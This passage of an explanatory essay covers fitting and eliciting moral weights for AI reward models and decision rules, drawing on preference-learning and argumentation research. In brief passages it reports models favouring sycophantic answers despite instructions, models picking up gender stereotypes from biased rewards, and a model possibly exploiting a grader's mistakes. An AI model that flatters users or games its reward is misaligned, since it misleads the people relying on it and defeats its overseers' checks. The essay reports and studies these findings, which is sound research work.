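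But Go and colleagues compared the scores, not the weights. Suppose helpful answers are nearly always detailed. One fit might give both features a weight of 0.24, and another might give helpfulness 0.40 and detail 0.08. The two fits would agree on almost every answer's score. The same problem arose with the niece's hunger and pleasure. Go and colleagues' features probably overlap too, since helpfulness includes much of what the others measure.

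Changing the model that scores the features is a harsher test. Go and colleagues found the largest weight on helpfulness (0.246) when GPT-3.5 scored the features, and on whether the answer fails to consider the context (0.420) when a smaller model, Flan-T5, scored them. Detail and factuality ranked second and third with both models, and the researchers describe the order of the weights as generally consistent except for a few features.

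The constitution in Gaebler and colleagues' study discourages sycophancy, which they measure by how far an answer shifts towards what the user wants to hear. The fitted weight for sycophancy was negative for one model, close to zero for another and positive for the third, Gemma. Gemma had been given the instruction, but its rankings still favoured sycophantic answers. Because the weight was explicit, the researchers could see this and correct it. They also fitted a version in which desirable features could not have negative weights and undesirable ones could not have positive weights, much as the designer of a normative graph fixes the direction of each reason by hand.

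It's unclear how much of the difference between the three models came from their values and how much from the way they scored the answers. Sampling error may also have contributed, since the researchers estimated 89 weights from only 800 rankings of two to nine answers each.

### One number for several kinds of reason

Knoks and Slavkovik ask what a reward in reinforcement learning could represent in moral terms. It could represent a reason for or against an action, or how good the action is in some respect. It cannot represent whether the action is right, because rewards come in degrees and rightness doesn't. Most actions have several reasons for and against them, but the standard set-up gives each action in a situation only one reward. In their example, smoking gives immediate pleasure but is bad for one's health, and neither reason can be read off a single number. Their doubt about adding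 up different kinds of reason, such as promises and harms, applies here too.

One response is to give the agent a separate reward for each value. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss such a system by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which ranks the values and maximises the highest-ranked first. They think it helps because it allows for several kinds of reason, but they object that the ranking is the same in every situation, whereas the relative importance of moral reasons can change.

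A weighted sum of named features answers the first objection for anyone who can inspect it. Suppose one answer gains 3 for being useful and loses 3 for being dangerous, and another scores zero on both counts. Both total zero, but the separate terms show that only the first involves a conflict. The language model in training receives only the total, which gives it no more information about the reasons than a neural reward model's score would. It therefore can't learn from the reward alone to justify its answers by those reasons. The normative graph also reduces each option to a total before it reaches a verdict, so adding is not itself the problem. The question is whether the machine that acts can still use the separate terms to explain its choice.

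Context is harder to handle. Both Go and colleagues and Gaebler and colleagues give each feature a single weight across all prompts, so their methods face the same objection as the fixed ranking. Mu and colleagues allow some variation by using different features for different kinds of request. For example, an apology belongs in a firm refusal but is not part of the ideal answer to a safe question. Sun and colleagues go further by multiplying each criterion's weight, *w*, by its relevance to the prompt, α(*x*). In the terms of a normative graph, *w* is a default weight, α(*x*) × *w* is a final weight, and a relevance of zero acts as an undercutter. However, a small neural network calculates the relevance from the words in the prompt, so an inspector can see that a criterion counts for less in a given case but not which fact made the difference.

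All of these rewards remain open to the objection that reasons differ in kind, because adding reasons up assumes a common unit. The normative graph, which Knoks helped to design, relies on the same assumption.

Knoks and Slavkovik also want the moral reward to be separate from the agent's other goals. They criticise a program that learned to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts, because its learned reward mixes a penalty for eating them with rewards for playing well. They see no principled basis for calling its behaviour moral. OpenAI's total reward mixes safety with helpfulness in a similar way. A designer can inspect the rule-based part separately, but *R*ₕ is a single neural score that nobody has broken down.

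### From the weights to the trained model

Fitted weights can describe the labels even if a model trained with them does not act on them, and a model can act on weights that do not describe the labels.

Gaebler and colleagues had a model recommend one of two jobs to someone, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They changed more and more of the training labels to favour the stereotypical job, until all of them did. Neural reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the language models trained with them, which then also recommended films by gender. With the weighted sum, the recommendations hardly changed. Its criteria included whether a model treats people differently because of their gender, but not which gender benefits, so it could barely represent the stereotype. Its weights must therefore have described the labels badly, which in this case made it a better reward.

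OpenAI's results show the opposite gap. The reward almost never ranked a worse refusal above the ideal one, yet the medium-sized model trained with it gave the ideal refusal only 76.7 per cent of the time. Knowing how a model behaves therefore requires testing the model as well as the reward.

Gaebler and colleagues provide the best evidence that trained models respond to the weights. They changed selected weights while keeping the prompts, candidate answers and training procedure the same. For each prompt, they picked the candidate with the highest total and trained the model to imitate it. Increasing the weight on conservative arguments and reducing the weight on liberal ones made the models' answers more conservative, even on topics left out of training. Penalizing sycophancy reduced how much a model's rating of a text depended on whether the user claimed to like or dislike it. This effect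 extended from poems and mathematical solutions to arguments, though the ratings still differed somewhat.

Raising the weights for helpfulness also made the models' answers more harmful, although the weights for harm stayed the same. This was expected, because the researchers had chosen requests for which the more helpful answer was also the less safe one. They trained only one model per setting and chose from fixed sets of answers. A model that could search freely for high-scoring answers might find ones that exploit the grader's mistakes.

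These experiments support the claim that changing a weight moves behaviour in the intended direction, but they don't show that the model gives each consideration the same relative importance as the reward does. In this procedure, the model learns only from the winning answers, just as a learner of moral weights may see only verdicts. Two sets of weights that pick the same winners produce the same training data, so the model cannot have learned which set its developers used.

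## Choosing cases and questions that narrow the weights

If two sets of weights lead to the same verdict as each other in every training case, only a new case where their verdicts differ can distinguish them. A designer who writes their own cases can look for such a case and ask the expert to judge it.

### Cases that separate the weights

If the niece's hunger and her pleasure always appear together, the verdicts fix only their combined weight. The designer can separate them with a pair of cases that differ in one fact. Suppose there was no theft, and the man has both his promise and his own pleasure as reasons to eat the cake. The expert judges that he must give it to his niece if she is hungry and would enjoy it, but must eat it himself if she would enjoy it but has just had lunch. Her hunger changed the verdict, so it weighs more than zero. If the verdict had stayed the same, her hunger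 might still have had some weight, so the designer should make the opposing reasons strong enough for one fact to change the verdict.

A pair of this kind tests the weight of hunger against only one set of background facts. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) cites Shelly Kagan's 1988 argument, which used contrasting cases, that the weight of one feature can depend on the others. A designer who suspects that another fact modifies the weight of hunger should repeat the pair with that fact present and then absent.

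Other gaps call for other cases:

| What the verdicts leave open | Case to add |
|---|---|
| The weight of a theft that the thief always regrets | The same theft without regret |
| The weight of a promise that never binds | The promise still in force |
| An upper limit for a reason that always wins | Enough lesser reasons to threaten it |
| Whether "both permitted" means an exact tie | The same choice with a small benefit added to one side |

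Telling an extra reason from an amplifier takes cases at more than one level of stakes. Return to the man who can help either his wife or some strangers, where each person's benefit weighs *s*. Suppose the marriage both multiplies the weight of his wife's benefit by *k* and adds a separate reason of weight *m*. He must help the strangers once their number exceeds

(*k* × *s* + *m*) ÷ *s* = *k* + *m* ÷ *s*

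If the marriage only amplifies the reason to help, *m* is zero and the expert switches at the same number of strangers whatever the stakes. If it is only a separate reason, *k* is 1 and that number rises as the stakes fall. Suppose we have learned from verdicts about strangers alone that saving a life weighs 1,000 and mending a leg weighs 100, and that the expert switches at about three strangers for lives and about twelve for legs. Then *k* + *m* ÷ 1,000 = 3 and *k* + *m* ÷ 100 = 12, so *m* is 1,000 and *k* is 2. The marriage therefore both amplifies the reason to help and adds a separate one.

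### Halving the weight set

In Ross's case of the two beneficiaries, two verdicts put the weight of the promise between 1 and 500 units of good. The best next question is whether the agent may break the promise to do 250 extra units of good, because either answer removes half of the range. Nine questions, each at the middle of the remaining range, narrow it to less than one unit. Nine questions at random points would leave a range of about 90 units on average, if every value was equally likely to begin with. Computer scientists use the term "active learning" for choosing each question based on the earlier answers.

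Market researchers call the same idea, applied to several weights, the polyhedral method. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) describe how it works in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*. The computer looks for a comparison that divides the assignments of weights that are still possible roughly in half. It then discards the half that the answer rules out, and repeats.

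The most useful cases are those near the balance point, where the possible weight assignments disagree about which option wins. Suppose 90 per cent of the assignments in the set favour one option and 10 per cent favour the other. If the chance of each answer matches these shares, the answer will remove 18 per cent of the set on average. A question that splits the set evenly always removes half.

The table shows how the bounds tighten in the example of the harm, the promise and the pleasure. Suppose the expert's weights are 10, 6 and 1, but the computer isn't given them. The first row shows what follows from the three original verdicts, and each later row adds one question. The last column gives the percentage of all ways of dividing the total weight that fit the verdicts so far.

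| Question | The agent must | Promise ÷ harm | Pleasure ÷ harm | Divisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three original verdicts | – | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 12.5 |
| One harm or two promises? | Keep the promises | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 4.2 |
| One harm, or a promise and two pleasures? | Prevent the harm | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.25 | 2.4 |
| Two harms or three promises? | Prevent the harms | 0.5 to 0.67 | 0 to 0.25 | 1.5 |

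The answers also settle cases that the expert wasn't asked about, such as three pleasures against the harm. We now have 2*p* > *h* and *h* > *p* + 2*e*. Doubling the second inequality gives 2*h* > 2*p* + 4*e*. Since 2*p* > *h*, it follows that 2*h* > *h* + 4*e*, so the harm outweighs even four pleasures. The pleasure might still weigh nothing, unless the expert also rules that the agent must provide it when nothing else is at stake. All this assumes that two promises weigh twice as much as one.

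A weight set can have a small volume and still be long and thin, which leaves some ratio of weights almost unknown. Wei and colleagues point out that the usual method can make a series of nearly parallel cuts, and that nobody has proved that it always converges on a single answer. They instead make rounds of cuts at right angles to each other, through the centre of the smallest ball that encloses the set. They prove that the greatest distance across the set then shrinks by at least a fixed proportion in every round.

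### How many questions it takes

Without control over the cases, a learner may never find the weights. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) give a simple proof in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*. If one option in every case is better in every respect, it wins whatever the weights are, so the verdicts reveal nothing about the weights, however many there are.

A learner that can construct its own cases does far better. Ge and colleagues run a binary search along each dimension of the weight set. Let *d* be the number of reasons, scale the weights to add up to 1, and let ε be the permitted distance between the estimated weights and the true ones. The number of questions then grows in proportion to

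*d* × log(√*d* ÷ ε)

Halving the permitted error takes about one more question per reason. For an error of 0.05, the method needs at most 25 questions with six reasons and about 340 with fifty. But an error of 0.05 is much worse with fifty reasons, because their average weight is only 0.02.

No method can do much better. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) proves that the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to *d* × log(1 ÷ ε). Each reply can only be the first option, the second, or neither, so a few replies can't distinguish a large number of possible weightings.

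To get their figure, Ge and colleagues assume that reasons add up, that the expert never makes a mistake, and that the designer may invent any case, even one that requires finely adjusting how strongly a reason is present. Real cases often can't be adjusted this way. Balcan and Long (2012), in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, let the learner choose only from a pool of existing cases, and ask how many labels it needs to predict verdicts accurately. With random cases, the number grows with *d* divided by the error rate. When the learner requests labels only for cases near its current dividing line, the number grows roughly with *d* times the logarithm of 1 divided by the error rate. Cutting errors from 10 per cent to 1 per cent therefore takes about ten times as many labels with random cases, but only about twice as many with chosen ones. This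 result requires correct labels and a regular spread of cases, such as a bell curve, which yes-or-no facts don't have.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* also tested active learning on people. In the study, 26 members of academic communities compared the results of imaginary transplant policies on six measures, including years of life gained and miles travelled by donor hearts. Participants could answer "too close to call". They needed about 40 questions each on average, ranging from 17 to 74, to reach an error of 0.05. In simulations, random questions had not reached the required precision after 250.

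Each participant then made ten new comparisons, and the fitted weights predicted 80 per cent of the firm answers. Accuracy rose to 93.6 per cent when the researchers allowed errors of up to 0.1 in the difference between the totals, so most of the wrong predictions were for near-ties. The method achieves its promised precision only for someone who answers from fixed weights, which people do imperfectly.

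### When the answers are unreliable

Halving leads the computer to the hard cases, where people most often reverse their answers. If the expert had mistakenly judged that the harm outweighed two promises, the computer would have permanently discarded every assignment in which a promise weighs more than half as much as the harm, including those with the true ratio of 0.6.

Keswani and colleagues simulated judges with various failings to see when active learning is worth using. Each judge weighed three to 15 features and answered up to 50 comparisons. They tested two active methods against random questions. One picked comparisons near its current dividing line, and the other, a Bayesian method, picked those expected to be most informative.

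Both active methods did better than random questions while a judge's weights stayed fixed. When the judge changed their mind partway through a session with five features, the Bayesian method recovered and overtook random questions within 20 comparisons, even if the judge had switched to entirely new weights. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active methods, which had chosen questions based on answers that no longer applied, often did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse.

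Active learning also helped less as the mismatch between the computer's model and the judge grew, and it lost most of its advantage when the mismatch was large. In some simulations, the judge followed a decision tree, or let one feature change the importance of another, as a modifier does, while the computer fitted a plain weighted sum. In others, the judge relied on features that the model left out.

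Inconsistent answers mattered less when the weights stayed fixed and the judge made mistakes in close cases. The Bayesian method still beat random questions then, but it gained almost nothing when the weights fluctuated from one question to the next. Keswani and colleagues suggest repairs, such as giving early answers less influence when a judge is still forming a view, but most of them require the designer to know which problem the judge has. Mixing some repeated and some random questions into the sequence would help the designer find out.

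Another remedy is to choose questions that people can answer. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) notes that a robot that picks questions only to rule out as much of the weight set as possible may ask people to choose between options they find equally good. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) instead choose the question with the most information gain, which is the computer's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty the person would have.

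Suppose that a harm weighs 4 and a promise weighs either 2 or 6, with equal probability, and that the judge follows the logistic formula with a noise level of 1. The computer can't predict which the judge will choose, but whichever weight is correct, the judge will pick the weightier reason 88 per cent of the time. The answer therefore gives about 0.47 bits of information, and 1 bit would be enough to decide between the two weights. A choice between two identical promises is equally unpredictable, but the judge would choose at random, so the answer would give no information about the weights. In Bıyık and colleagues' user study, choosing questions by the information they were expected to give produced easier questions and faster learning.

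A designer can also repeat a question and take the majority answer. In Ge and colleagues' analysis, the number of repetitions needed grows with 1 ÷ (*q* − ½)², where *q* is the chance of a correct answer in the closest cases that matter. An expert who gets these right 55 per cent of the time needs 25 times as many repetitions as one who gets them right 75 per cent of the time. Repetition helps only if the expert has forgotten the earlier answers.

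### Asking for degrees of wrongness

People can often say which of two wrong acts is worse, and this reveals things that verdicts can't. The weights (4, 2, 1), (100, 2, 1) and (4, 2.9, 1) gave the same verdict in every case with at most one harm, one promise and one pleasure. Now ask which is worse, letting the harm happen in order to keep the promise or breaking the promise for the sake of the pleasure. If an act is worse the further it falls behind the better option, the first is worse when

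*h* − *p* > *p* − *e*

On the first two assignments, letting the harm happen is worse, by 2 to 1 and by 98 to 1. On the third, breaking the promise is worse, by 1.9 to 1.1. The expert's answer therefore excludes at least one assignment. This doesn't require assuming that two promises weigh twice as much as one.

Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, calculated how much comparisons can reduce the number of questions a learner needs. Their learner has to label every case in a pool, and may ask either for a case's label or for which of two cases lies further from the dividing line. With *N* yes-or-no facts there are 2ᴺ possible cases, and a learner that asks only for labels may have to ask about all of them. If it can also ask for comparisons, the number of questions grows roughly with *N*². For 20 facts, 2ᴺ is over a million and *N*² is 400.

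The saving depends on the cases having short exact descriptions, such as lists of yes-or-no facts, or on a clear gap between the cases and the dividing line. If neither condition holds, comparisons may save almost nothing, even in three dimensions. Kane and colleagues also warn against asking for whatever would be most informative, because earlier experiments went badly when the questions were too complicated for people.

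Numerical ratings would narrow the weights further. If the expert said one wrong was exactly twice as bad as another, the answer would give an equation, as an exact tie does. But few people could give such ratings with confidence. People may also rate an act as worse because of the agent's motive, which is not among the reasons being weighed.

Explanations in the expert's own words are another source of information, but they are hard to use. Thirteen participants in the heart transplant study explained their choices. Language models given the explanations predicted at most 79.2 per cent of the participants' new answers, compared with 82.3 per cent for the fitted weights alone.

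### Working back from final strengths

An expert who could state the final weight of every consideration in a case would give the computer even more information. The computer would then have to infer the default weights from the final ones. Researchers in argumentation call this the inverse problem. In their graphs, arguments attack one another, each argument starts with an initial weight between 0 and 1, and a formula turns the initial weights into final strengths.

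In *The Inverse Problem for Argumentation Gradual Semantics*, Oren, Yun and colleagues (2022) look for initial weights that produce a desired ranking of arguments. Their program chooses target strengths that match this ranking, then adjusts one initial weight at a time by bisection, which means repeatedly trying the middle of a range and keeping the half that contains the answer. The best strategy was to start with the argument furthest from its target, relative to the target's size. It found a solution in every test, on graphs of up to 150 arguments.

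Oren and colleagues identify two conditions without which there may be several solutions or none. Raising an argument's initial weight must raise its final strength, and final strengths must change without jumps as the initial weights vary. One well-known formula fails the second condition because its final strengths settle at 0, ½ or 1, so no initial weights could give an argument a strength of 0.9.

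A follow-up, Oren, Yun and colleagues (2022), in *Analytical Solutions for the Inverse Problem within Gradual Semantics*, replaces the search with an exact calculation for a whole class of formulas. In one of them, an argument of initial weight *w* has the final strength *x* = *w* ÷ (1 + *B*), where *B* is the total final strength of its attackers. Therefore

*w* = *x* × (1 + *B*)

The researchers prove that no formula in the class produces the same final strengths from two different sets of initial weights. *Abstract Weighted Based Gradual Semantics in Argumentation Theory* (2024) also solves the problem for a family of formulas.

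This formula is the same as Alcaraz and colleagues' first mixed formula without amplifiers. If an expert rates the regretted theft at 1 and the regret at 2, the theft's default weight is 1 × (1 + 2) = 3. Undercutters violate the first condition, because a promise that the mother has released has a final weight of zero whatever its default weight.

A ranking of the considerations would not be enough to determine the weights, because the program sets the target strengths itself, and different targets in the same order would lead to different weights. The calculation requires numbers from the expert, but the people interviewed about kidney patients could give only relative weights.

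### Acting before the weights are known

A machine may have to act long before it has asked all its questions. It can then use all the weights that fit the verdicts so far, as decision analysts already do. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) compares options under every compatible assignment of values, and *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012) applies the same test to imprecisely described options, which would suit cases where the severity of the harm is uncertain.

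A machine that acts only on settled cases is like the learner in Kane and colleagues' method. That learner may decline to label a case, but if the answers it received were correct, every label it gives is correct.

Referring an unsettled case to a person also helps the machine learn. The weight set contains assignments that give different verdicts on the case, so any ruling will exclude some. After the questions in the table, the machine could put the harm ahead of four pleasures without help, but would have to refer a choice between the harm and five pleasures. If the person ruled that the agent must prevent the harm, the upper limit on the pleasure's weight would fall from a quarter of the harm's weight to a fifth.

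To allow for mistaken verdicts, the machine can treat a verdict as evidence only that the chosen option's total is not far below the other's. A mistake in a close case then doesn't rule out the true weights. But the weight set is larger, so the machine settles fewer cases and sends more of them to a person.

The ranges in the last row of the table are useful to an inspector, but the machine should calculate with the full list of inequalities, because only the list records how the weights constrain one another. At the upper limits of their ranges, a promise and two pleasures would together weigh 1.17 times as much as the harm, so that case would look unsettled, although the expert has already ruled on it. The weights can't both reach those limits, because if the promise weighs two thirds as much as the harm, each pleasure must weigh less than a sixth as much.
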